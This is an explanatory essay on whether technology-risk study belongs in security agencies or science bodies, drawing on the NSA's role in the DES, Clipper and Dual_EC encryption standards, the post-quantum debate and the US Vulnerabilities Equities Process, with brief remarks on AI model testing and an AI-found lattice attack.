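# Putting technology risk in security agencies: what cybersecurity and biodefense suggest for AI

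## Three places to put a technology risk, and three ways to judge the result

Every government that considers a technology dangerous has to decide which part of the state will study the danger. Any body given the job has to do much the same work, finding out what the technology can do, who might misuse it, how likely that is and what would reduce the harm. But each body has its own staff, secrecy rules and other duties, and these may shape the answer. Cybersecurity and biodefense both have a long record on what changes when a government puts a security agency in charge of the study instead of a science or regulatory body. Cybersecurity is the protection of computers and networks. Biodefense, which grew quickly in the United States after 2001, is preventing, detecting and responding to deliberate biological attack.

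Governments have mostly chosen among three placements. Some put the work inside an intelligence agency, as Britain did by making its National Cyber Security Centre part of Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the country's eavesdropping service. Others set up a civilian agency with a security mandate, which defends against attackers but does not spy. Examples are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the US Department of Homeland Security, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Others leave the work with a science or standards body that consults the security agencies, as the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does on encryption. CPO Magazine's *New Cybersecurity Executive Order Takes on Election Interference Sanctions, Encryption Standards* describes a Trump administration order that developed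 the roles of both NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, in introducing encryption that can resist a quantum computer.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. A standards body that lacks its own experts may defer to the intelligence agency it consults, in which case the organisation chart doesn't show who really decides. Officials and companies now disagree about where the testing of AI models belongs. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, leaves the director of the NSA to determine which models a voluntary scheme for early government access will cover.

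### The paired missions of the NSA and GCHQ

The NSA and GCHQ each do both signals intelligence and information assurance. Signals intelligence is spying by intercepting communications and breaking into networks. Information assurance is protecting a government's own communications and systems. In a 2013 mission statement, the NSA described its defensive task as keeping foreign adversaries from "sensitive or classified national security information", and its spying task as collecting and distributing intelligence from foreign signals. By 2020 the agency was calling information assurance "cybersecurity" in its *Mission & Values*, but it still paired the two tasks.

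The obvious case for giving one agency both jobs is that they require the same skills. A mathematician who can find the weakness in a cipher can help read a foreign government's messages or repair her own government's cipher, and a state that splits the jobs has to hire for that skill twice. In 2004 the NSA argued more broadly that intelligence gives the nation an advantage over its adversaries, information assurance stops others from gaining one, and both therefore promote "information superiority for America and its Allies". This goal is coherent, but it differs from making a technology safe for everyone who uses it. If the agency finds a flaw in a product that both its own citizens and its targets rely on, keeping quiet may serve superiority, while telling the manufacturer would serve general safety. Officials call this conflict the equities problem. A standards institute can also mishandle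 such a flaw, but it has no spying mission that would benefit from its mistakes.

The UK Parliament's *Intelligence Services Act 1994* sets out GCHQ's two jobs. Under section 3, GCHQ may monitor, make use of or interfere with electromagnetic and other emissions and the equipment that produces them. It may also give advice on cryptography and the protection of information. GCHQ may spy only for national security, for the country's economic well-being in relation to people abroad, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. A minister can issue a warrant that makes interference with property lawful, but only if the minister thinks the action necessary and is satisfied that it is proportionate.

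The advisory function has no such list of permitted purposes. In 1994 the UK Parliament let GCHQ advise the armed forces, government departments and organisations approved in a manner that the Prime Minister specified. Amendments have since opened the advice to other organisations and to the general public, in Britain or elsewhere. GCHQ's director has a statutory duty to ensure that the agency discloses only what its functions or criminal proceedings require. GCHQ can publish a great deal under that rule, because advising the public is now one of its functions, but it still needs a reason to publish, whereas scientists usually publish unless they have a reason not to.

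### How classification works, and who can check it

Classification is the formal marking of government information as secret. In the United States, presidents set most of the rules. Under President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official with the authority to classify had to judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and had to be able to identify or describe the damage. The level depended on the expected damage: "Confidential" for damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. The information also had to concern a subject on the order's list. Three of those subjects cover much of what someone studying dangerous technology would write down: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the development or use of weapons of mass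 destruction.

Secrecy also spreads from one document to the next. Under the order, anyone who summarised classified material had to carry its markings into the new text, even if they had no authority to classify anything themselves. So if staff at a science body that consults security agencies build a secret finding into their own report, that part of the report becomes secret too, without anyone there deciding that it should. Obama's order required writers to put such material in a separate addendum where they could, but this helps only if the rest of the argument holds up without it.

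To read a classified document, a person needs three things: an official decision that they are eligible (a security clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that particular information. The holder of the document must decide whether each reader has a need to know. So two cleared teams can work on the same problem without seeing each other's results, and the leading university expert on a pathogen may be unable to review a government assessment of it.

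The order also barred officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare anyone embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They could not classify basic scientific research with no clear relation to national security, and in cases of significant doubt they had to leave the information unclassified. Only someone who has read a document can notice a breach, so the White House relied on insiders. People with authorised access could challenge a marking and appeal to a panel drawn from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the office of the intelligence director and the president's national security adviser. The Information Security Oversight Office, inside the National Archives, could inspect agencies on site and reported to the president every year. All of these bodies belong to the executive branch, and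 an agency head who lost before the panel could appeal to the president.

There are also checks from outside the executive. In the United States, the congressional intelligence committees can question agencies behind closed doors, and a judge in a freedom-of-information case can examine a withheld document in private. Inspectors general investigate from within and report to both Congress and the agency's head. Britain's 1994 Act originally provided for a commissioner, a tribunal for complaints and an Intelligence and Security Committee of parliamentarians. Later statutes replaced these with successor bodies. GCHQ may also open its records to the state auditor, under arrangements that a minister approves.

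These people are mainly equipped to check whether an agency obeyed the law and spent its money properly. Few of them could judge whether a laboratory method was valid or a probability estimate well founded. Rival specialists who hold no official position usually scrutinize scientific work in that way, but need-to-know rules exclude them.

### Securitization

Besides secrecy, a security agency brings the word "security" itself. A group of scholars called the Copenhagen School has argued that this word changes how a society handles a problem. The standard account of the idea is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. It defines securitization as presenting an issue as a threat to survival, in a way that makes exceptional measures acceptable. The issue need not be military. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists the five sectors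 in which the three looked for securitization: military, environmental, economic, societal and political.

*Securitization Theory*, by Baele and Thomson, describes a process with three parts. It starts with a speech act. The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that some sentences perform an action rather than merely describe one, as when a person makes a promise or names a ship. For Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, a leader who declares that something threatens a nation's existence is likewise performing an action, by claiming a right to act outside the usual rules. Next, the audience has to accept the claim. Until it does, there is only a "securitizing move", which can fail. If the audience accepts, the exceptional measure follows, an action that people would otherwise have rejected or at least argued over at length.

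Baele and Thomson consider President Obama's remarks on Ebola in September 2014 a clear case. He called the epidemic a potential threat to global security, made it a national security priority and announced a military command centre in Liberia under an army general. This may not have gone far outside normal politics, since the soldiers were there to support civilian efforts. But it shows how quickly describing a disease as a security threat can bring in a new institution to deal with it.

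The three authors thought securitization was usually bad because it limits debate, and they preferred to see issues return to ordinary bargaining. Stefan Elbe's work on HIV/AIDS, which Baele and Thomson summarise, finds both benefits and harms. Treating the epidemic as a security threat raised awareness and brought in resources. It also favoured national responses over international cooperation, and pushed the response toward military and intelligence organisations with the power to override patients' civil liberties.

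McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, objected that the theory focuses too much on what leaders say at a particular moment. Issues can become security issues gradually, through bureaucratic practice, without any dramatic speech. This matters for placement because a government can move an office from one department to another by memorandum. Other scholars responded by widening the theory to count practices such as linking security databases with ordinary ones, or founding specialist institutions, as ways of securitizing an issue. Their critics complain that the concept now covers almost everything. That is a fair worry about the theory in general, but the wider version is more useful for comparing agencies, because the transfer of a task can then count as evidence even if nobody made a speech about it.

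### Openness, civil liberties and quality

Securitization theory gives reasons to expect problems when a security agency is put in charge of a technology risk, but whether those problems occurred has to be checked against the record. Using the same three criteria for each case makes the cases comparable.

Openness concerns what a body publishes, how fast it publishes, and whether outsiders can check the result. A body scores high if it publishes a report with its method and data while the decision is still open, and low if it issues only a press release with a conclusion. More openness is not always better, because announcing a software flaw before the manufacturer has a fix ready helps attackers. The fair test is whether officials withheld only what would do harm, and only for as long as it would.

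The civil liberties criterion covers the burdens that the work places on people. The relevant questions are whether the body collects private communications or benefits from their collection, whether scientists must pass background checks to enter their own laboratories, and whether they can appeal if they fail. Prosecutions also count, especially for conduct that caused no injury, as do limits on speech, including rules that require researchers to submit manuscripts for approval before publication.

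The quality of the risk work is the hardest of the three to observe. The signs of good work are methods tested against known answers, reviewers with no stake in the outcome, and errors that the body found and corrected. A published correction is a good sign because every body makes mistakes, but only some look for their own. Where openness is low, an outsider cannot tell excellent secret work from poor secret work. Information about it comes out through leaks, lawsuits and declassification, and people seldom leak a sound estimate. The public record may therefore make secret agencies look worse than they are, or better if their worst errors are still secret.

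The way problems are assigned also complicates all three yardsticks. Governments tend to give intelligence agencies the problems that involve hostile states, secret sources and weapons, which would be hard to study openly in any setting. A secretive and error-prone programme inside a security agency may therefore owe its faults to the problem rather than the placement, just as patients in intensive care die more often than patients on other wards because they are sicker. Causation can also run the other way, since a government that already wants secrecy will choose an agency that is good at it.

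Some comparisons reduce the difficulty. We can compare two countries that place the same task differently, as Britain and Germany have with cybersecurity. We can also compare records from before and after one country moved a task. Both comparisons are imperfect, because countries differ in their laws and enemies, and a government usually moves a task after a scare, when new money and public attention arrive with the new agency. The most telling evidence is a document that shows the mechanism at work, such as a memorandum recording that officials held back a defensive finding because the agency's spies wanted to use it.

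## The NSA and civilian encryption standards

Encryption standards are published methods for scrambling data that banks, browsers and government departments share so that their equipment can work together. The NSA had been advising NIST and its predecessor on these American standards for about forty years when an email from October 2004 came out in 2014. In it, Don Johnson of the security company Entrust told a NIST cryptographer that the NSA had ruled out a safer way of choosing a constant in a new standard, and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea in public.

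### The Data Encryption Standard

In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, asked the public for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. Few people replied, and the bureau asked again in August 1974. IBM submitted a design, and the bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate it. In 1977 the bureau adopted IBM's cipher as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

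DES encrypts text in blocks of 64 bits using a secret 56-bit key. Someone without the key can try all 2⁵⁶ possibilities, about 72 quadrillion, and each extra bit doubles that number. IBM's earlier cipher, Lucifer, had used 128-bit keys. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten examined the decision for a review by NIST's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). He wrote that the original proposal had a 64-bit key and that he knew of no technical reason to shorten it, since a 64-bit version would have run just as fast. NIST had no written record of how the decision was made.

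At a workshop in August 1976, officials from the bureau said that trying every key would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most participants thought a purpose-built machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The price fell further than he expected, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. Most of the scientists consulted by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had expected DES to stay adequate for five to ten years. They were right, but the government kept renewing the standard into the 1990s.

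Critics were also suspicious of the S-boxes, eight tables central to DES. In each of the cipher's sixteen rounds, every S-box replaces six bits with four. The tables had changed during development, and IBM would not share all its design criteria because the NSA had asked it not to discuss sensitive findings from testing. Some cryptographers feared a trapdoor, a secret weakness that would let anyone who knew of it break the cipher.

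Around 1990, cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets a machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes in the key with an operation that cancels out when the two messages are compared, so the difference that enters an S-box does not depend on the key. Each S-box turns certain input differences into certain output differences more often than chance would. An attacker who can predict the difference through nearly all the rounds can start to work out the key.

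*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains why DES resisted this attack surprisingly well. Coppersmith was on the IBM team, which knew of the attack by 1974 and designed the tables to withstand it. One rule ensured that an attacker's prediction for any table in use would be right at most one time in four. Other rules ensured that a difference would pass through at least 1.6 tables per round on average, or about nineteen tables over twelve rounds. Nineteen such predictions in a row would all be right less than once in 200 billion attempts. Biham and Shamir's best attack needed the victim's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages.

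IBM kept the attack secret after talks with the NSA. According to Coppersmith, publishing the design criteria would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers and cost the United States an advantage over other countries. (GCHQ was keeping a similar secret, its own discovery of public-key encryption.)

Supporters of the NSA can fairly say that the critics were wrong about the S-boxes. For about fifteen years, the public used a cipher that insiders had strengthened against an attack unknown to outsiders. But the NSA may not deserve the credit. Felten lists the S-boxes among the agency's helpful contributions, while Coppersmith describes the tables as IBM's work, and the Senate committee found only that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with them and had not tampered with the design. The record does trace the shorter key to the NSA. A cipher with no hidden shortcuts and a key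 short enough to find by trying every possibility would have suited an agency with both missions, since only an organisation with a large budget could have read the traffic. None of these accounts proves that the NSA wanted the short key for that reason, but the suspicion is reasonable, and Felten thought the episode might be an early sign of mixed motives.

The civil liberties record from these years is also mixed. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the engineers' professional association that publishing some cryptography research might break export rules. The Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own and that the government had not harassed researchers. But it found that vague regulations were discouraging research, and that the National Science Foundation had agreed to let the NSA help review grant proposals in cryptography. The foundation regarded the NSA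 as the only place in government with competent experts.

### The contest over who sets the standards

In September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which made the NSA's director the national manager for the security of government telecommunications and computers. The directive covered both classified information and "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security. In 1986 the president's national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy that extended "sensitive" to other government interests, including economic, financial and agricultural information. Under that definition, an intelligence agency might have a say in protecting almost anything in a civilian department's files.

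Congress objected, and the White House withdrew Poindexter's policy in March 1987. The Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed the following January, gave the Bureau of Standards responsibility for protecting sensitive unclassified information in federal computers. The Defense Department and the NSA kept responsibility for classified and military systems. The law also required the bureau to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate.

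A 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA set up a working group, with half its members from each agency, to review whether new security techniques for civilian systems were "consistent with the national security of the United States" before the public saw them. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and it could then go to the president. NIST could take no action until the dispute was settled. The NSA could therefore delay a civilian standard by disagreeing, and the public would not have known that the standard existed. Felten wrote that if the memorandum gave the NSA a veto, this was inappropriate and possibly inconsistent with the law. The relevant clause of a 2010 revision has no appeal procedure or ban on action, but it still requires the private review.

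Congress never tried to separate NIST completely from the NSA. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 confirmed NIST's responsibility for civilian standards and, as NIST noted in 2014, directed it to consult agencies such as the NSA to avoid conflicting standards.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let investigators with legal authority listen in. The NSA designed its cipher, Skipjack, and classified the design. Skipjack's 80-bit key was about 17 million times harder to guess than a DES key, so the chip offered stronger protection than DES against eavesdroppers other than the government.

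The arrangement was called key escrow. Every chip had an identification number and its own secret key. The government would split that key into two parts and deposit one with NIST and the other with an office in the Treasury, so neither could use it alone. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a new session key. The sending chip then transmitted a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's number, a 16-bit checksum and a copy of the session key encrypted with the chip's own key. The whole block was encrypted with another key, which all the chips shared. Investigators could decrypt the block with the shared key, read the chip's number, obtain the two parts of its secret key from the escrow agents and recover the session key. To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the checksum was correct.

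NIST made the system a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a flaw he had found by testing a prototype card. A random block passes a 16-bit checksum about once in 65,536 tries, and Blaze's card could check a block in about 38 milliseconds, so a sender could find a passing forgery in about 42 minutes on average. The receiving device would accept the forgery and decrypt normally, while investigators who opened it would get a useless session key. The delay made the attack impractical for telephone calls but not for sending files. The NSA replied that people who wanted to evade wiretaps would choose simpler methods. This was probably true, but it implied that the system would not catch the people it was meant to catch.

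In 1993 the government invited five outside cryptographers to study the secret cipher, Skipjack, and they reported no significant risk that a shortcut could break it. Their judgement has held up, as nobody has publicly broken the full cipher since the NSA declassified it in 1998. The mistake was in the surrounding system, and it was found by an outsider who had a device to experiment on and was free to publish. Clipper sold poorly, and the government gave it up within a few years.

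### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

Clipper's access for investigators was public, but NIST's 2006 standard for random numbers contained an algorithm, Dual_EC_DRBG, that probably gave the NSA secret access. Computers make secret keys from random numbers, so someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. A generator starts with a small amount of true randomness, keeps it as a secret internal state, and uses it to calculate a long series of outputs. Some outputs travel openly over the network, so nobody should be able to work back from an output to the state.

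Dual_EC relies on an elliptic curve, a set of points that satisfy a particular equation and that can be added together to give other points on the curve. Adding a point P to itself s times gives the point sP. Computing sP from s and P is easy, but recovering s from P and sP is infeasible on a large curve. The standard fixes two points, P and Q, on a curve that uses 256-bit numbers. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, set out the steps, writing x( ) for the horizontal coordinate of a point:

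- The generator replaces its old state s₀ with a new one, s₁ = x(s₀P).
- It calculates r₁ = x(s₁Q), discards the top 16 bits and outputs the remaining 30 bytes.
- For more output it repeats the process, so the next state is s₂ = x(s₁P).

Suppose that someone knows a number d such that P = dQ, and sees those 30 bytes. They try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. For the right one, the curve equation gives back the point R = s₁Q. (It also gives a mirror image of R, but either point leads to the same answer.) They then multiply by d:

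dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

The horizontal coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next state. From s₂ they can calculate every later output, including the ones that become secret keys. They can tell which of the 65,536 guesses was right by comparing the predictions with further output.

Finding d from P and Q alone is as hard as breaking the curve. But whoever chose the points could have known d by picking a secret number e, setting Q = eP and calculating d from e. Johnson wrote in a 2004 email that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key", which fits this description. It would have been safer to derive Q by a public procedure that made it much harder for anyone to know d. Johnson wrote that the "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it".

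### How the algorithm became a standard

The NSA supplied the algorithm and the points, but Bernstein and colleagues found no document published at the time that named it as the source. Several NSA employees took part in NIST's public workshop on random numbers in July 2004, where Johnson presented the design. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, which he justified by its "increased assurance".

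NIST was in a poor position to disagree with the NSA because nobody on its staff had expertise in elliptic curves. John Kelsey, the NIST cryptographer who received Johnson's email, wrote in a draft that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for one of "the NSA guys" to check the passage. NIST, a science agency, was formally setting the standard with the NSA's advice, but the NSA made the decisions about this algorithm.

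Even so, NIST received two warnings that it could understand without expertise in curves. By 2005 researchers had told the industry committee in which NIST was working that whoever chose the points might hold a trapdoor. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification. NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but advised against doing so, and products that used other points could not pass its certification tests. In 2006 academics showed that the output was biased. NIST could have fixed the bias by discarding more bits of each output, which would also have left a trapdoor holder with too many possibilities to try. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

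In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization was far along in drafting a standard for random number generators that did not include Dual_EC. The American delegation objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement that included it. The organisation published a standard with Dual_EC in 2005.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the possible trapdoor at a cryptography conference, but did not accuse anyone of having used it. In reply to a critical article, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm. NIST staff later told their reviewers that they had asked whether the algorithm had a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether a standard should include an algorithm that could have one.

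### The Snowden documents and the NSA's defence

In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. One described a "SIGINT Enabling" programme whose aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing standards. According to the *Times*, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness that the Microsoft researchers found. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default generator in the company's BSAFE software library.

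Nobody has published the number d, so there is no strict proof that the NSA created a trapdoor. Felten thought it "highly likely", and the email, the memos and the payment together make an innocent explanation hard to believe.

Richard George, who was technical director of the NSA's defensive arm from 2003 to 2011, offered an explanation in a talk in May 2014. He said that the agency wanted Dual_EC for its own use, expected no one else to choose something so slow, and had told NIST to let other people use any points they liked. This is plausible, and NIST also said that the Defense Department was already using the algorithm. But it doesn't explain the certification rule, the instruction to Johnson or the payment to RSA, and Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on any of them. The agency's own use isn't good evidence of safety either, because a trapdoor to which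 only the NSA has the key poses little risk to the NSA.

George also said he had challenged critics to choose their own points and demonstrate the attack in practice, and that no one had. A team that included Bernstein and his co-authors had posted such a demonstration the month before. They could not use the NSA's points without knowing d, so they put their own points into four software libraries and attacked TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. On a small research cluster, recovering the state took under three seconds for one version of BSAFE, about an hour for another, and between one and three hours for Microsoft's library. The open-source library OpenSSL had a bug that stopped Dual_EC from running, so probably nobody had ever used it there.

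The number of people exposed is uncertain. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) said the algorithm was not widely used, because experts had long distrusted it. NIST counted more than 50 certified products that included it, though it may never have been switched on in many of them. The users at greatest risk were those who had accepted RSA's default and had no reason to know which generator they were running.

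### Juniper and the problem of the changed lock

The case of Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, is evidence against the argument, sometimes made by defenders of secret access, that a trapdoor is harmless if only one government can use it. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Stephen Checkoway and other academics then reconstructed what had happened by comparing versions of the software.

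Juniper used Dual_EC with its own Q and said that a second generator would process the output before anyone saw it. Because of a programming error, the firewalls skipped the second generator, and raw Dual_EC output appeared on the network. In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's Q. Anyone who knew the d that matched the new Q could passively decrypt traffic sent through the firewalls' encrypted tunnels. The change went unnoticed for about three years.

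Changing one constant in the algorithm changed who held the key, so the intruder did not need the NSA's secret number. The algorithm otherwise went on working normally. Felten had warned in 2014 that all the suspected NSA trapdoors in NIST standards would also make users less safe against other attackers. He also pointed out that a software company, or a malicious employee, could substitute its own points. No one has shown that the NSA planted Juniper's code, but Juniper would have had little reason to use such a slow generator if NIST had not standardised it.

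### The loss and repair of trust in NIST

NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC within days of the reports in September 2013. That December, President Obama's Review Group on intelligence urged the government to support encryption standards and not undermine them. In the spring of 2014, NIST removed the algorithm from the draft standard and opened its records to outside reviewers. It published emails, presentations and committee notes from the algorithm's development, and later its memorandum with the NSA. NIST was more open than the NSA during the review. Its staff gave the reviewers a frank history of their own errors, while the NSA sent no one to the main meeting and had to clear its correspondence with NIST before the reviewers could read it.

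In July 2014, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology told NIST to hire more cryptographers, to hold open competitions where it could, and to make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when warranted. NIST promised to acknowledge all NSA contributions in future standards. NIST (2015) replied that it had changed its processes and investments, and it adopted the revised procedures in March 2016.

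The reviewers wanted NIST to keep listening to the NSA. Felten noted that the agency had "enormous expertise" and had corrected a real weakness in an early version of a widely used algorithm for fingerprinting data. NIST would issue worse standards if it ignored such advice. But the NSA often kept its reasons secret, and the resulting doubt extended even to NIST's digital signature standard. The NSA had chosen the starting values for the standard's recommended curves. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA understood, the agency could have found a weak one by trying about a million starting values. There is no evidence that it did, and the reviewers knew of no such class of curves, but NIST could no longer rule it out. Felten advised NIST to generate new curves in public.

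### The dispute over post-quantum encryption

The next set of standards tested whether the repair had worked. A large quantum computer could break most of the public-key encryption now in use, including elliptic curves, so in 2016 NIST began an open international competition for replacements. In 2024 it standardised ML-KEM, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. ML-KEM relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It has no fixed pair of unexplained constants like P and Q, so there is no obvious way to hide a trapdoor of the Dual_EC type in it.

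Since then, the debate has been over whether to use ML-KEM alone or together with an elliptic curve. In the "hybrid" form, an attacker must break both. Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that in October 2025 Bernstein, who co-wrote the Dual_EC history, alleged that the NSA and GCHQ were trying to push NIST toward weaker standards without the hybrid layer. He argued that so many post-quantum proposals have already failed that a second layer is good engineering. The dispute took place mainly in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that maintains TLS, where a working group was considering a document on using ML-KEM alone.

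Supporters of the document said that a single method is simpler and has less overhead. LWN, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that this did not persuade opponents, because Firefox and Chrome already used hybrids and the elliptic-curve part added little overhead. By July 2026 the group was holding its third round of final comments. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Andrew Lee, an opponent, claimed that the previous round had gone 22 to 21 against publication and that the chairs had never published the count. He also complained that an NSA employee who had never appeared on the list before had written in support from his agency address. These are a campaigner's claims. An NSA employee commenting under his own name is still more open than the NSA was in 2004.

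In the same discussion, *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Dukhovni (2026) replied that the document was informational, carried a "not recommended" flag, and would tell people how to use ML-KEM alone if they had already chosen to. Salz (2026) likewise thought that the IETF's job was to specify options and not only to pick the best. Another participant, whom Dukhovni quotes, wrote that distrust of the NSA "is not a technical argument".

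That is true of the mathematics, but the history still matters when deciding how much safety margin to keep. Dual_EC also entered NIST's standard as one option among several, and a certification rule and a payment made it a default. DES is the closer parallel. Nobody has shown that the NSA knows of a flaw in ML-KEM that others do not, just as nobody found such a flaw in DES's S-boxes. The choice is again whether to give up some margin on the advice of an agency that might benefit. This time the agency shares more of the risk, because ML-KEM is in the suite of algorithms that the NSA requires for US national security systems, and a foreign mathematician could discover a weakness in lattices as easily as an American one. That was never true of Dual_EC's secret number d.

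The margin began to look more valuable in late 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published four theoretical papers describing a new way to attack the mathematics behind lattice encryption. Unreleased versions of its Claude model had found the attack. According to ynet's *ה-AI מאיים על ההצפנה של האינטרנט*, the company said the attack had no practical effect on present systems but lowered long-term confidence in lattices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agreed that the attack would need computing power that does not exist.

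On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes an investor, Nic Carter, who took this as a sign that the NSA trusts lattices, since it still recommended the same suite. The ynet report adds that the NSA's new advice also reflected the hybrid approach, which, if true, means the agency has moved closer to its critics' position.

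The announcement was another case of the NSA giving advice while keeping some of its reasons secret. The NSA said that AI companies had told the government of findings that affected some encryption systems already in use, but InfoCom's *Η NSA ζητεί άμεση επιτάχυνση της μετάβασης στη μετακβαντική κρυπτογραφία* (2026) reports that the agency did not say which ones. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office, the NSA said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, endorsed a faster move to NIST's standards. Carter thought that either a laboratory had found a faster way to break the older encryption on ordinary computers, or the NSA was worried about the lattice result after all. Users would have reason to doubt the older encryption in the first case and its lattice-based replacements in the second.

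## The NSA's choice between using and reporting software flaws

If the NSA did build a trapdoor into Dual_EC, that was unusual. Most of the weaknesses that an intelligence agency uses are programmers' mistakes, and the agency only has to find them and decide whether to tell the manufacturer. A zero-day is a flaw that the manufacturer does not know about. The NSA used one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. A few months after it warned Microsoft, hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea and Russia used the same flaw in attacks that disrupted hospitals, factories and ports.

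### What the NSA gains from a flaw, and who bears the risk

The flaw was in SMB, the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files and printers. When an old version of SMB received a certain kind of list from another computer, it could miscalculate the list's length, reserve too little memory and write the surplus over neighbouring data. An attacker who prepared the list carefully could run commands with full control of the computer. The attacker needed no password, and the owner didn't have to click on anything. The NSA called its tool for exploiting the flaw EternalBlue.

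Until Microsoft learned of the flaw, the NSA could get into a great many of the Windows computers it could reach over a network. In May 2017 Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg of the *Washington Post* quoted a former employee who called the intelligence haul "unreal". Rob Joyce, who led the NSA's hacking unit before he became the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, argued more generally for keeping some flaws secret. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he wanted to use them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". A flaw soon loses most of its usefulness to the agency once it is reported, because the manufacturer sends the fix to everyone, including the agency's targets.

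While the NSA keeps a flaw secret, everyone else who uses the software remains vulnerable, including hospitals, banks and the US government. Nobody else can exploit the flaw as long as only the NSA knows about it. But if a rival finds it, the rival can break into the same computers, and the NSA may not notice. The flaw is still just as useful to the NSA's spies, so they still have a reason not to report it, even though keeping it secret now helps the rival too.

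Let V be the value of one more year of spying with a software flaw, p the chance that someone hostile obtains the flaw that year, and H the harm they would then do. If reporting had no drawbacks, keeping the flaw would be worthwhile only when V > pH. An agency can estimate V from its own intelligence reports, but it has to guess p and H, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Reporting also has a drawback, because attackers can study the fix to identify the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed the fix.

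### How the Vulnerabilities Equities Process works

The US government decides whether to use or report a software flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP. The process grew out of a cybersecurity directive that President Bush signed in January 2008, and officials wrote the first version in February 2010. Pressure to report flaws also came from inside the NSA. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel recall in *After the Flood* (2026) that some flaws were so dangerous that the agency's own hackers wanted to tell the manufacturers. Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, and Healey is a scholar at Columbia University who has worked for CISA.

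For several years the process was little used. Daniel told the journalist Kim Zetter that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and only internally (Zero Day, *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*). The public learned of the VEP in April 2014, after Bloomberg reported that the NSA had long known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and, to support its denial, revealed that the government had a process "biased toward" disclosure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation then sued to obtain the policy, and a largely readable copy came out in 2016.

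The government voluntarily published a new charter in November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presented it as a response to demands for openness after the government lost control of some of its own hacking tools. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) gives priority to disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

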